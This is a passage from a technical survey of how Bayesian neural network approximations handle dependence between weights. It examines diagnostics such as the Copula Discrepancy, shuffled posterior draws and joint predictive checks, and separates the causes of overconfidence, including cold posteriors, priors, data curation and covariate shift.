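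## Checks aimed at dependence between parameters

To separate errors in dependence from other errors, one can remove the marginals before comparing two distributions, or test quantities that combine several weights or predictions. Aich and colleagues' Copula Discrepancy, a diagnostic for stochastic-gradient samplers, removes the marginals and compares the dependence in a set of draws with the dependence in the target distribution.

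### How the Copula Discrepancy works

The calculation handles two variables at a time:

1. Replace each value by its rank among the n draws, divided by n + 1. This gives n points (uᵢ, vᵢ) in the unit square. Ranks keep the order of the values but not their size, so the marginals no longer matter.
2. Choose a family of copulas with one parameter θ, which sets the strength of the dependence, and estimate θ from the points.
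3. Convert the estimate θ̂ to Kendall's tau and measure its distance from the target's tau:

CD = |τ(θ_target) − τ(θ̂)|

Kendall's tau compares every draw with every other draw. Two draws are concordant if the one with the larger first value also has the larger second value, and discordant if the order reverses. Tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The draws (0.2, 1.1), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.7) form one concordant and two discordant pairs, so tau is −1/3.

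Aich and colleagues use two copula families. In the Clayton family, very low values tend to occur together, and τ = θ/(θ + 2). In the Gumbel family, very high values tend to occur together, and τ = 1 − 1/θ. They estimate θ in two ways. The moment version computes τ from the draws and solves for θ. The likelihood version chooses the θ that maximises Σᵢ log c_θ(uᵢ, vᵢ), where c_θ is the copula density. It takes longer, but it uses the positions of the points in the square as well as their order.

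### What the three experiments found

In one experiment, Aich and colleagues tested whether the likelihood version can distinguish two copulas with the same tau. They compared a target Gumbel copula (θ = 2.5) with draws from that same copula and with draws from a Clayton copula (θ = 3). Both copulas have a tau of 0.6. With 10,000 draws, the average discrepancy over 100 repetitions was 0.020 for the Gumbel draws and 0.047 for the Clayton draws.

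The averages are clearly different, but 0.020 is too high for a correct sample of that size. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws should have cut it by about a factor of three, but the value fell only from 0.0210 to 0.0205. Aich and colleagues attribute the remainder to finite-sample error, but it looks more like a bias in the fitting or the simulation.

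Another experiment reversed the roles, with a Clayton target and Gumbel draws. It added two competing methods, the kernel Stein discrepancy and the plain difference between the target's tau and the tau of the draws.

| Check | Average with 100 draws | Average with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in tau | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Copula Discrepancy, likelihood version | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Kernel Stein discrepancy (on its own scale) | 717 | 2,150 |

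The plain difference went to zero because the two taus are equal. The likelihood version and the kernel Stein discrepancy both still indicated a mismatch, but the kernel Stein discrepancy varied far more between repetitions.

The moment version would have failed here too. Since θ̂ is the parameter whose tau equals the measured value τ̂, converting it back gives τ(θ̂) = τ̂, and the formula becomes

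CD = |τ(θ_target) − τ̂|

This equals the plain difference in tau. Aich and colleagues derive this identity while proving that the moment version is consistent. They advise using the likelihood version when the tails matter, but the practical result in their abstract, choosing a sampler's step size, uses the moment version.

In that experiment, Aich and colleagues ran stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics on a two-peaked Gaussian mixture with ten step sizes between 0.00001 and 0.1. They estimated the target's tau from a long run of an exact sampler. Effective sample size was highest at the largest step, where the draws scattered far from both peaks. They report that the Copula Discrepancy had a clear U shape and that using it to choose a step size led to the smallest one.

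Their table does not support this. The average discrepancy was 0.472 (95% interval 0.452 to 0.493) at the smallest step and 0.493 (0.492 to 0.495) at the largest. The second-smallest step averaged 0.506, worse than the largest. All ten averages lie between 0.472 and 0.506, so every step size missed the target's tau by about half a unit. The effective sample size was only about 3 for each run of 2,000 draws, which gives very little information about tau.

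Every version of the diagnostic also requires knowing the dependence between the target's parameters in advance. For a neural network, that would usually take a long HMC run, and anyone who has one can compare predictions directly.

Aich and Aich (2025), in *Copula-Stein Discrepancy*, try to remove the need for a reference sample by applying Stein's method to the copula density c. The result is a single number for any number of variables, which they prove is sensitive to tail dependence. The calculation needs the gradient of log c, which for weight j is

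∂ log c / ∂uⱼ = [ sⱼ(w) − d log fⱼ(wⱼ)/dwⱼ ] / fⱼ(wⱼ)

The score sⱼ is the same one that the kernel Stein discrepancy uses, but fⱼ is the exact marginal density of weight j, which nobody knows for a neural network. The theorems also assume that the gradient of the log copula density grows more slowly than 1/u near the edge of the square. A Clayton copula violates this assumption, because its gradient grows like θ/u when v is held fixed.

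### From two variables to a network's weights

Aich and colleagues tested only synthetic pairs of variables, but a network with 1,000 weights has 499,500 pairs, and an image classifier the size of ResNet-18 has about 63 trillion.

With 499,500 tests at the 5% level, about 25,000 pairs would fail by chance even if every draw came from the exact posterior. The standard (Bonferroni) correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 independent draws and little true correlation, only a tau error above about 0.11 would then be statistically significant. Much smaller errors can matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 weights with pairwise correlations of 0.01, MFVI's variance is about eleven times too small in one direction, although each pair's tau is off by only 0.006. Detecting an error of that size in any one pair would take about 300,000 independent draws.

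Aich and colleagues suggest combining the pairwise values into a maximum, mean or weighted sum, or building a vine copula, which assembles a joint distribution from pairs, but they leave the details to future work. Huk and Damoulas (2025), in *Diffusion and Flow-Based Copulas*, explain why it is difficult to fit one copula to many variables. Archimedean copulas, which include Clayton and Gumbel, can represent only symmetric dependence, and even their deep-learning versions have reached only about 20 variables. Vine copulas leave out part of the dependence, and the number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of variables.

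Weight symmetries cause false alarms that no statistical correction can remove. For example, the posterior of the network with two hidden units has equivalent peaks at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Two draws from the same peak are equally likely to be concordant or discordant, and two draws from different peaks are always discordant, so the exact tau is −0.5. An approximation that describes one peak perfectly has a tau of 0, which gives a discrepancy of 0.5 even though its predictions are almost exactly right.

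Even without symmetries, the discrepancy does not show whether predictions are overconfident. For a Gaussian, τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ, so the two-weight ridge with correlation −0.9 has a tau of −0.71. Aich and colleagues restrict both of their families to positive dependence, so using them here would first require reversing the sign of one weight. Any approximation with independent weights has a discrepancy of 0.71, whatever its marginal variances. MFVI is one such approximation, and it is too uncertain at the input (1, 1) and too certain at (1, −1). A Gaussian with the correct correlation but a tenth of the correct variances has a discrepancy of 0 and is overconfident at every input.

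### Shuffling posterior draws

The definitions of marginal and dependence suggest a check that measures the effect on predictions directly:

1. Collect S draws of all the weights from a posterior that includes dependence, such as a long HMC run. Arrange them in a table with one row per draw and one column per weight.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every weight keeps exactly the same set of values, so the marginals do not change, but the values in a row no longer belong together.
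3. Compute the network's predictions from the original rows and from the shuffled rows, and compare their variances at each input x:

R(x) = Var[f(x, shuffled w)] / Var[f(x, original w)]

Losing the dependence makes predictions at x overconfident if R(x) is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. On the ridge, R is 10 at (1, 1), 0.53 at (1, −1) and exactly 1 at (1, 0), where the prediction uses only one weight. The check needs only a second round of predictions, with no further training or sampling. A single shuffle leaves small chance correlations between columns, so averaging over several shuffles is better.

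Shuffling isolates the effect of dependence because it keeps the marginals correct, whereas MFVI removes dependence and also narrows the marginals. On the ridge, MFVI's variance at (1, −1) is about a fifth of the variance after shuffling. In the network with one hidden unit and two possible kink positions, shuffling raises the variance in the gap from 0.25 to 0.69, so shuffling does not reproduce the overconfidence of an independent approximation fitted to the data.

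Symmetries can distort this check as well. If the draws for the two-unit network come from both peaks, shuffling them produces weights such as (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which compute the wrong function. R at x = 1 is then about 200. Farquhar found that HMC draws can form several peaks, so it is safer to shuffle only draws that stay around one peak.

One can also shuffle groups of columns together. If all the weights in a layer move as a block, the shuffle removes only the dependence between layers, which the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation also drops. Comparing this with a full shuffle shows whether dependence within or between layers matters more for the predictions.

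Shuffling does not seem to have a published record as a diagnostic for Bayesian neural networks, but statisticians have used the same step for another purpose. Perrakis, Ntzoufras and Tsionas (2013), in *On the use of marginal posteriors in marginal likelihood estimation via importance-sampling*, reorder the draws of each block of parameters so that the blocks become independent. They then average the ratio

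p(D | w) p(w) / ∏ⱼ p(wⱼ | D)

over the reordered draws to estimate p(D), the probability of the data under the model. If every weight is its own block, each ratio equals p(D) times the copula density at that draw, so the ratios are all equal only when the weights are independent. On the ridge, their variance is 4.3 times their squared mean. The spread of the ratios therefore measures the total dependence, but it gives no direction and it explodes as the number of correlated weights grows. Perrakis and colleagues recommend putting strongly correlated parameters in the same block.

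Comparing SWAG with its diagonal version on ImageNet is close to a large-scale shuffling test, because dropping a Gaussian's covariances has the same effect as shuffling each parameter's values independently across draws.

Huk and Damoulas describe a way to remove dependence gradually, which they use for modelling data. They convert each variable to a standard Gaussian scale and mix it with fresh independent noise:

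z(t) = e^(−t) z(0) + √(1 − e^(−2t)) ε

The marginals stay the same at every t, while the dependence gradually disappears. Applying this to posterior draws would show how much dependence an approximation can lose before its predictions change. On the ridge, t = 0.35 halves the correlation. The variance at (1, 1) is then 5.5 times the exact value, while the variance at (1, −1) has fallen by only a quarter.

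### Simulation-based calibration with joint test quantities

Modrák and colleagues tested how well simulation-based calibration detects wrong dependence, using a model with two unknown means whose exact posterior has correlation 0.8. They replaced the posterior with two independent Gaussians with the correct means and variances. The histograms for the individual parameters stayed flat. Histograms for the likelihood and for the sum, difference and product of the parameters all revealed the error fairly quickly, and the likelihood was the first to show a serious problem.

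For the sum, the exact variance is 0.9 and the approximate variance is 0.5, so the histogram is U-shaped. For the difference, the exact variance is 0.1 and the approximate variance is again 0.5, so the histogram is hump-shaped.

The same check works for predictions. Suppose every simulated dataset again has the ridge as its posterior. MFVI's 95% interval for the prediction at (1, 1) contains the true value 99% of the time, but its interval at (1, −1) contains it only 46% of the time. Twenty fits are enough to detect an error this large, because the interval at (1, −1) would miss about 11 times instead of once. With the correct marginals and no correlation, that interval contains the true value 84% of the time, and it would take closer to 100 fits to be sure that something was wrong.

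Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood of the whole dataset as a default test quantity, alongside the individual parameters. But the likelihood can be useless for detecting overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. If all the training inputs of the ridge lie on the line x₁ = x₂, the likelihood depends only on the sum of the weights. An independent Gaussian with variance 0.1 per weight has the correct variance for that sum, so its likelihood histogram is flat, even though its predictive variance at (1, −1) is 19 times too small. Modrák and colleagues also suggest testing the predictions that matter most to the user. In this example, testing the prediction at (1, −1) would expose the error.

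They prove that one test quantity, the ratio of the exact posterior density to the approximate one, detects every possible error. Its histogram is flat only if the two distributions are the same. They consider it impractical because it requires the exact posterior density. This objection is weaker for a variational approximation, because ranking the draws for one dataset requires the ratio only up to a constant. The ratio p(D | w) p(w) / q(w), which k̂ also uses, therefore gives identical ranks. Its histogram still can't separate errors in dependence from errors in the marginals unless the marginals are known to be correct.

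Each additional test quantity raises the chance of a false alarm or, if one corrects for the number of tests, lowers the power of the check. A few well-chosen predictions are therefore better test quantities than the products of all pairs of weights. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the same simulations to correct the intervals as well as to test them. Recalibrating each weight separately would not correct the dependence between weights.

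### Predictions at several inputs

Checks on predictions avoid the problem of weight symmetries. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, found that chains that had not converged in weight space could still give accurate predictive distributions. But checking predictions one input at a time can miss errors in dependence. In the ridge example, an independent Gaussian with the correct marginals gives the correct variance at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but the correlation between the two predictions is 0 instead of the exact posterior's −0.9.

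Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, measure how well regression models estimate these correlations. With Σ(x, x′) as the covariance between the function values at two inputs, the correlation is

ρ(x, x′) = Σ(x, x′) / √( Σ(x, x) Σ(x′, x′) )

In linear regression, Σ(x, x′) is xᵀSx′, so it depends on the covariances between weights. When the data come from a known Gaussian process, the true correlations are available, and one can compute the correlation between them and a model's estimates. Wang and colleagues call this correlation the metacorrelation.

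Real data offer no true correlations. The joint likelihood of several test outcomes might seem a good substitute, but Wang and colleagues found that it depended almost entirely on the predictions at single inputs. They therefore replace each model's means and standard deviations with those of a reference model and keep only its correlation matrix C:

XLL = log N(y; μ_ref, diag(σ_ref) C diag(σ_ref))

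They call this the cross-normalized log-likelihood. They group inputs five at a time, choosing ones that are strongly correlated under the reference model, because randomly chosen inputs are usually almost uncorrelated. Each model serves as the reference in turn. The table shows the average rank of five methods over eight real regression datasets, from 0 (best) to 6 (worst).

| Method | Dependence between weights | Average rank |
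|---|---|---|
| HMC | any | 1.82 |
| Deep ensemble | between separate solutions | 1.91 |
| Noisy natural gradient | structured Gaussian | 3.88 |
| MFVI | none | 4.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | fixed, not learned from data | 4.73 |

Two methods that work with distributions over functions, a Gaussian process and a functional Bayesian network, had average ranks of 2.02 and 2.28. The structured Gaussian did better than MFVI on six of the eight datasets but still ranked well below HMC. Dropout had the worst average rank, even though it did well on the likelihood of single predictions. Ranks don't show the size or direction of an error, so these results establish that MFVI estimates the correlations poorly, but not that it is overconfident.

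Wang and colleagues also tested whether the correlations are useful in transductive active learning, where the test inputs are known in advance and the learner picks the training examples that carry the most information about the predictions there. For Gaussian predictions, an outcome at x gives −½ log(1 − ρ²) nats of information about f(x′), where ρ is the correlation between the two. With little noise, an outcome at (0, 1) on the ridge gives 0.83 nats about the prediction at (1, 0). Under a model with independent weights this information is zero, so the learner would never pick that example for that purpose. On synthetic data, success at this kind of active learning had a correlation of 0.76 with the metacorrelation.

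In the same tests, choosing the example with the highest predictive variance gave results unrelated to the accuracy of the variances. This weakens the case for using such active learning to test uncertainty, including in the Naval dataset experiment by Foong and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues made the final predictions with one fixed model, whereas each of Foong and colleagues' models was trained on the examples it selected.

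*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to classification and illustrates it with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on a single flip, but the chance of two heads in two flips is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. Only the joint prediction shows that flipping the second coin once would reveal how it always lands.

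Their benchmark draws a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units, uses it to label points in two dimensions, and trains each method on between 1 and 1,000 of them. The loss for k test points is

d_k = E[ log p(y₁, …, y_k) − log p̂(y₁, …, y_k) ]

where p is the probability under the network that made the labels and p̂ is the probability under the method being tested. Osband and colleagues tuned each method on a combination of d₁ and d₁₀.

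| Method | Accuracy | ECE | d₁ | d₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| MFVI | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

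A hypermodel is a network that generates another network's weights from a random input. Prior functions are fixed random networks added to the members of an ensemble so that the members disagree where there are no data.

Accuracy, ECE and d₁ barely distinguish the methods, but d₁₀ does. A single network treats the ten labels as independent given the inputs, so its d₁₀ should be, and is, about ten times its d₁. MFVI's d₁₀ was no better than the single network's, so its distribution over the weights added no useful information about how the ten labels depend on one another.

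Osband and colleagues also tested the methods, apart from Langevin dynamics, which needed too much computation, on a decision task with 1,000 possible actions, each described by 50 numbers. At each of 50,000 steps, a method drew one function from its approximate posterior and took the action that function rated best. The total reward lost by not taking the best action was strongly correlated with d₁₀, but not significantly with d₁. The ranking of methods by d₁₀ also held when the researchers varied the activation function and the width of the network that made the labels.

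These results do not show that independent weights caused MFVI's poor joint predictions. The plain ensemble does not treat weights as independent, yet its d₁₀ was almost as bad as MFVI's. Adding prior functions to the ensemble cut its d₁₀ by a quarter. In Wang and colleagues' regression tests, however, the ensemble ranked just behind HMC. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) found that attaching a small extra network to an ordinary one also improved joint predictions, with less computation than the other methods. Good joint predictions therefore do not require a distribution over all the weights.

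Joint predictive checks would be more informative about the cause if combined with shuffling. Shuffling the Langevin draws around a single peak and recomputing d₁₀ would measure how much of their advantage comes from dependence between weights. For linearised Laplace, the comparison needs no samples. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that this method is a Gaussian process and so gives joint predictions directly. The covariance between two predictions is g(x)ᵀΣg(x′), and setting the off-diagonal entries of Σ to zero removes the dependence between weights but keeps their means and variances.

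## Other causes of overconfidence and how to tell them apart

A Bayesian neural network can be overconfident relative to the data even when its approximate posterior has all the right correlations. The cause may be the model that defines the exact posterior, the way the training data entered that posterior, test inputs unlike the training data, or the fact that no posterior was computed at all. These causes can produce the same symptoms as missing parameter dependence, so telling them apart requires comparisons that change one thing at a time.

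### A single trained network

Ordinary training keeps one setting of the weights and ignores the uncertainty about them. Suppose that, at some input, the logit of a two-class classifier has mean 3 and variance 4 under the exact posterior. A single network with the mean logit gives its preferred class a probability of 95%. Averaging over the posterior shrinks the logit to 3/√(1 + 4π/8) = 1.87 under the approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues used, which lowers the probability to 87%. If the model is right, the preferred class is correct about 87% of the time at such inputs, so the single network is overconfident by nearly nine points.

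In Fadel and colleagues' experiments, a single network's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on all five datasets, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Averaging can correct this even if every network in the average is overconfident. If eight of ten sampled networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01, the average is about 0.79. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this is why their HMC predictions hardly depended on the scale of the prior. A wide prior favours very confident networks, but averaging networks with different predictions can still give calibrated probabilities.

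Sampling from the posterior does not always help. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) compared optimising a posterior with sampling from it as the training set shrank. On CIFAR-10 images, the optimised network's negative log-likelihood rose sharply with little data, while the sampled posterior's rose gently. On IMDB film reviews, the sampled posterior deteriorated faster, which Wenzel, Roth and colleagues took as a hint that the prior was at fault.

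### The cold posterior effect as evidence on direction

Much of the evidence about faulty models comes from the cold posterior effect, which Wenzel and colleagues named. They used a stochastic-gradient sampler on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a text network for IMDB. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and likelihood improved clearly once the temperature T fell below 0.1 and stayed better than at T = 1 down to 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also lowered the ECE on both tasks.

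This suggests that the predictions at T = 1 were too uncertain. If they had been overconfident, a narrower posterior would normally have made the likelihood worse, because confident mistakes lower it the most. The inference could be wrong, since cooling also moves the samples toward weights that fit the training data better, which can raise accuracy as well as confidence.

Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether the sampler was causing T = 1 to perform worse than cold posteriors. On synthetic data generated from the prior, with networks of one to three layers and ten units per layer, the sampler agreed with HMC, and T = 1 was best. On the real tasks, changing the batch size did not move the best temperature to 1. Extrapolating to infinitely many samples on CIFAR-10 gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.341 at T = 1, still worse than the cold posteriors. They concluded that the prior was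 a likely cause, although they had checked the sampler against HMC only on tiny networks.

Their sampler does not assume independent weights, so the MFVI explanation from linear regression cannot account for these results. Better predictions do not guarantee better calibration. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) found that cooling convolutional networks improved calibration on FashionMNIST but worsened it on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

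### A likelihood that misstates the noise

The likelihood specifies how noisy the observed outputs are. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that, in regression, raising the likelihood to the power 1/T gives exactly the same posterior as changing the noise variance from σ² to Tσ². If a modeller sets the noise variance to a quarter of its true value, the posterior is therefore the one the correct model would have at T = 1/4. If the prior is weak, the variance from the weights and the stated noise variance are both four times too small, and a 95% interval covers only 67% of outcomes.

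Classification has no σ² to adjust, as Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) point out in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, so the network's own class probabilities have to represent any noise in the labels. Aitchison (2020) argues in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that the usual likelihood overstates this noise for benchmark images, because the datasets' creators kept only unambiguous ones.

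In the argument's hypothetical setup, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the network gives class y a probability p for one labeller, the probability that all S choose y is pˢ. The correct likelihood for an included image is therefore the usual one raised to the power S, which matches a temperature of 1/S.

Suppose three people independently label an image, each calling it a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog otherwise, and the image is kept only if all three agree. They all say "cat" with probability 0.729 and all say "dog" with probability 0.001, so about 99.9% of the images like this that are kept have the label "cat". A network that predicted individual labellers perfectly would give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and look underconfident on the curated test set.

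Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 labels each, using one set of 12,500 randomly chosen images and another of the 12,500 on which the labellers agreed most. Each set had 2,500 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Cooling changed the test error and the log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the curated images but by only about 20% on the random ones. On CIFAR-10 images with about 50 labels each, the cold posterior effect was strong with one label per image and almost vanished with all of them. Adding random errors to the labels also removed the effect and eventually reversed it, so that temperatures near 1 did better than cold ones.

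Other results limit how much of the cold posterior effect curation can explain. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci and Roth, 2021) produced the effect by curating data artificially but did not find it in a real curated dataset. CIFAR-10 is also curated, yet the HMC study did not find the effect on it without data augmentation. Curation can make a network underconfident, but it is not an established explanation for the effect on standard benchmarks. For overconfidence, the main risk is choosing a temperature on clean benchmarks and then using it on data with unreliable labels, because at T = 0.1 each doubtful label counts ten times.

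### Data augmentation that miscounts the evidence

Data augmentation can also cause overconfidence by treating each label as more evidence than it provides. If training uses K altered copies of every image, such as flipped or shifted versions, treating the copies as separate observations multiplies the log-likelihood by K. When the copies add no information and the prior is weak, a linear regression with K = 10 understates the variance of its weights tenfold, and its 95% interval contains the true function value only 46% of the time.

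Standard sampling code makes a different choice. It draws one random copy of each image at every step, so on average it uses the log-likelihood

(1/K) Σₖ log p(y | xₖ, w)

which gives each copy a Kth of an observation's weight. This is correct if the copies are identical, but it undercounts the evidence if they differ in useful ways. Kapoor and colleagues showed in 2022, in work that Marek and colleagues extend, that this undercounting softens the likelihood and makes the network underfit. Cooling compensates by counting each copy more heavily.

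In Marek and colleagues' experiment with augmentation, a 20-layer residual network at T = 1 reached only 88% accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images and 89% on the test images. The HMC study described earlier found that cooling helped when the data were augmented and hurt when they were not. Noci and Roth conclude that augmentation is sufficient but not necessary to cause the cold posterior effect. Marek and colleagues report that the effect persisted when Nabarro and colleagues built augmentation into the model in a more principled way.

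### An unsuitable prior

The prior matters most where the data provide the least information. In the two-weight ridge with all the training inputs on the line x₁ = x₂ and a prior variance of 1.9, the exact predictive variance at (1, −1) is 3.8, and MFVI's is 0.38. With a prior variance of 0.19, exact inference also gives 0.38. We therefore cannot tell from that prediction alone whether the low variance comes from a missing correlation or from a prior that is too narrow.

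In a deep network, the effect of a prior on the weights is harder to see in the predictions. When Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for their residual network from a standard Gaussian prior, each draw assigned most images to just a few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, and networks with more layers or units needed lower temperatures.

Marek and colleagues found that the prior's confidence was a poor predictor of the posterior's. They varied the scale of a Gaussian prior so that the predictions of networks drawn from it ranged from nearly uniform to very confident. At T = 1, the posterior had low confidence on the training images at every scale. At cold temperatures, it could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from the prior were barely more confident than chance.

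Changing the shape of the prior has had mixed results. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found an ECE on IMDB of 0.029 with a Gaussian prior, 0.025 with a mixture of two Gaussians and 0.024 with a logistic prior, with accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Fortuin and colleagues chose priors that resembled the weights of ordinarily trained networks. In fully connected networks, priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian removed the cold posterior effect and improved accuracy, but calibration was worse on MNIST and better on FashionMNIST. In residual networks, a Gaussian prior that correlated neighbouring weights within each filter improved accuracy but strengthened the cold posterior effect. This effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent begins with little data. *Priors Matter* (2025), a paper on Bayesian Q-learning, reports that colder posteriors performed better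 in a set of small video games, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures.

Marek and colleagues instead placed a prior on the network's predictions for the training images. If ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, the logarithm of their prior is, up to a constant,

(α − 1) Σₖ max(log ŷₖ, v)

where v is a fixed lower limit, such as −10. Without that limit, the prior could not be a valid distribution over the weights. Values of α below 1 favour predictions that give some classes very small probabilities. Lowering α raised the network's accuracy on augmented CIFAR-10 from 88% to 99% on the training images and from 89% to almost 94% on the test images, nearly matching a cold posterior. When α was below 0.8, training from random weights failed, but it worked from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

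They also derived a second prior, proportional to the network's confidence raised to the power 1/T − 1. When the network's preferred class is the correct one, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives the cold likelihood exactly. At T = 0.1, the cold likelihood of a 0.99 prediction for the correct class is 2.6 times that of a 0.90 prediction, compared with 1.1 times at T = 1. A cold posterior is therefore close to an ordinary posterior whose prior assumes that the training labels are unambiguous. The same correction can be written as a change to the likelihood or to the prior, so a temperature sweep alone cannot show which was wrong.

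### Prior choice compared with inference method

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, varied the prior and the inference method together. They used Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with seven methods:

- two forms of MFVI, Bayes by Backprop and IVON;
- linearised Laplace with a diagonal curvature matrix;
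- four particle methods, which train several networks at once and push them apart, either in weight space or in function space.

They ran convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, with three runs per setting and no data augmentation. For a given inference method, the four priors gave almost the same accuracy at every temperature. The choice of method mattered much more. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for both forms of MFVI, varied for Laplace, and was weak for particle methods, though somewhat clearer for those that work in function space. The MFVI methods had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures.

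MFVI benefits most from cooling. Cheng and colleagues, citing the linear-regression results, suggest this is because missing correlations make it too uncertain on familiar inputs. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because particle methods differ from MFVI in covering several solutions as well as in dropping the independence assumption. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for every combination of method, prior, dataset and temperature. They had no reference sampler, and their calibration measure, the ECE, does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

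### Test inputs that differ from the training data

Exact inference can also fail when test inputs fall outside the region that the training data cover. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses MNIST to explain why. Some pixels near the edge are black, with value zero, in every training image, so the weights attached to them never affect a training prediction and their posterior equals their prior. If noise brightens such a pixel at test time, every sampled network multiplies its value by a random weight. A network trained to the peak of the posterior has set these weights to zero, so it ignores the pixel.

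In linear regression, the random weights would only widen the prediction, because they average to zero. In a network, they also change the average prediction. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 from a clean image, and brightening a pixel adds a term with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 under the posterior. Because the unit replaces negative inputs with zero, its average output rises from 1 to 1.76. The problem extends beyond black pixels. For a fully connected first layer with a Gaussian prior, the posterior equals the prior along any direction in which the training inputs never vary. The ridge with all its training inputs on the line x₁ = x₂ is an example.

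The loss of accuracy can be large. On severely pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC network was 44% accurate and a single network 69%, although the HMC network was more than five points better on clean images. On foggy MNIST digits, a convolutional network sampled with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. To test the explanation, the researchers added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This hurt the HMC network but barely affected the single one. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

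These experiments measure accuracy, so they establish a source of errors but don't show how confident the model is when it makes them. A model becomes overconfident relative to the data if its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. That can happen to a single network whose confidence is unaffected by the changed pixels, or to an exact posterior that averages over bad functions.

Missing dependence can make this failure less severe. It makes no difference for the weight on an always-black pixel, which is independent of the others under the exact posterior, so MFVI reproduces its prior distribution and has the same problem. When the training inputs don't vary along a direction that combines several pixels, the exact posterior has a ridge, and MFVI shrinks the variance along it. That makes MFVI too certain in linear regression, but in a network it also reduces the random contributions that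 damage accuracy. This may be one reason MFVI was more accurate than HMC on corrupted images.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is small. This prior makes the weights nearly certain along directions in which the inputs do not vary. It improved accuracy on many, but not all, kinds of corruption. But in the linear ridge example, it would make the prediction at (1, −1) almost certain, even though the training data provide no evidence about it. A prior that helps a network withstand noise can therefore create overconfidence when the correct answer changes along a direction in which the training inputs do not vary.

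### A test of cause

To find out whether the posterior approximation is responsible, one can keep the architecture, prior, likelihood and training data fixed and change only the approximation:

1. Use a point estimate at a peak of the posterior.
2. Put a diagonal Gaussian around that point.
3. Replace it with a structured Gaussian around the same point.
4. Combine structured Gaussians around several separately trained solutions.
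5. Run a reference sampler, such as a long HMC run.

Step 2 adds uncertainty about individual weights to step 1. Step 3 adds dependence between weights near one solution, step 4 adds disagreement between solutions, and step 5 removes what remains of the Gaussian assumption. Every step should use a temperature of 1 and no data augmentation, and all the Gaussians should use the same prediction method, either linearising the network or sampling its weights.

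Step 2 needs two versions, the structured Gaussian with its covariances deleted and an MFVI fit. The first isolates the effect of removing dependence, and the difference between the two versions measures how much MFVI shrinks the marginals. At every step, the researcher should record the width of the predictions at each input and the difference between average confidence and accuracy, separately for familiar and shifted test inputs.

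Which cause explains the overconfidence depends on whether the approximation's predictions are more certain than the reference's and whether the reference is calibrated on data.

| Approximation | Reference on test data | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | Calibrated | The approximation causes overconfidence. Steps 2 to 4 show whether missing dependence or missing solutions are responsible. |
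| Narrower | Miscalibrated | The model and the approximation are both wrong. The errors can cancel if the reference is underconfident and add up if it is overconfident. |
| Not narrower | Calibrated | The approximation's width is not the problem. Any overconfidence comes from worse average predictions, for example after failed optimisation. |
| Not narrower | Miscalibrated | The likelihood, the prior or a shift in the inputs is responsible. A more accurate posterior will not fix it. |

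The ridge shows why the second question matters. With a noise variance of 0.1, the exact predictive variance at (1, −1) is 3.9 and MFVI's is 0.48. If the squared errors there average 3.9, MFVI's variance is about eight times too small because of the approximation. If they average 0.48 because the prior was far too wide, the same MFVI approximation is calibrated and the exact posterior is underconfident.

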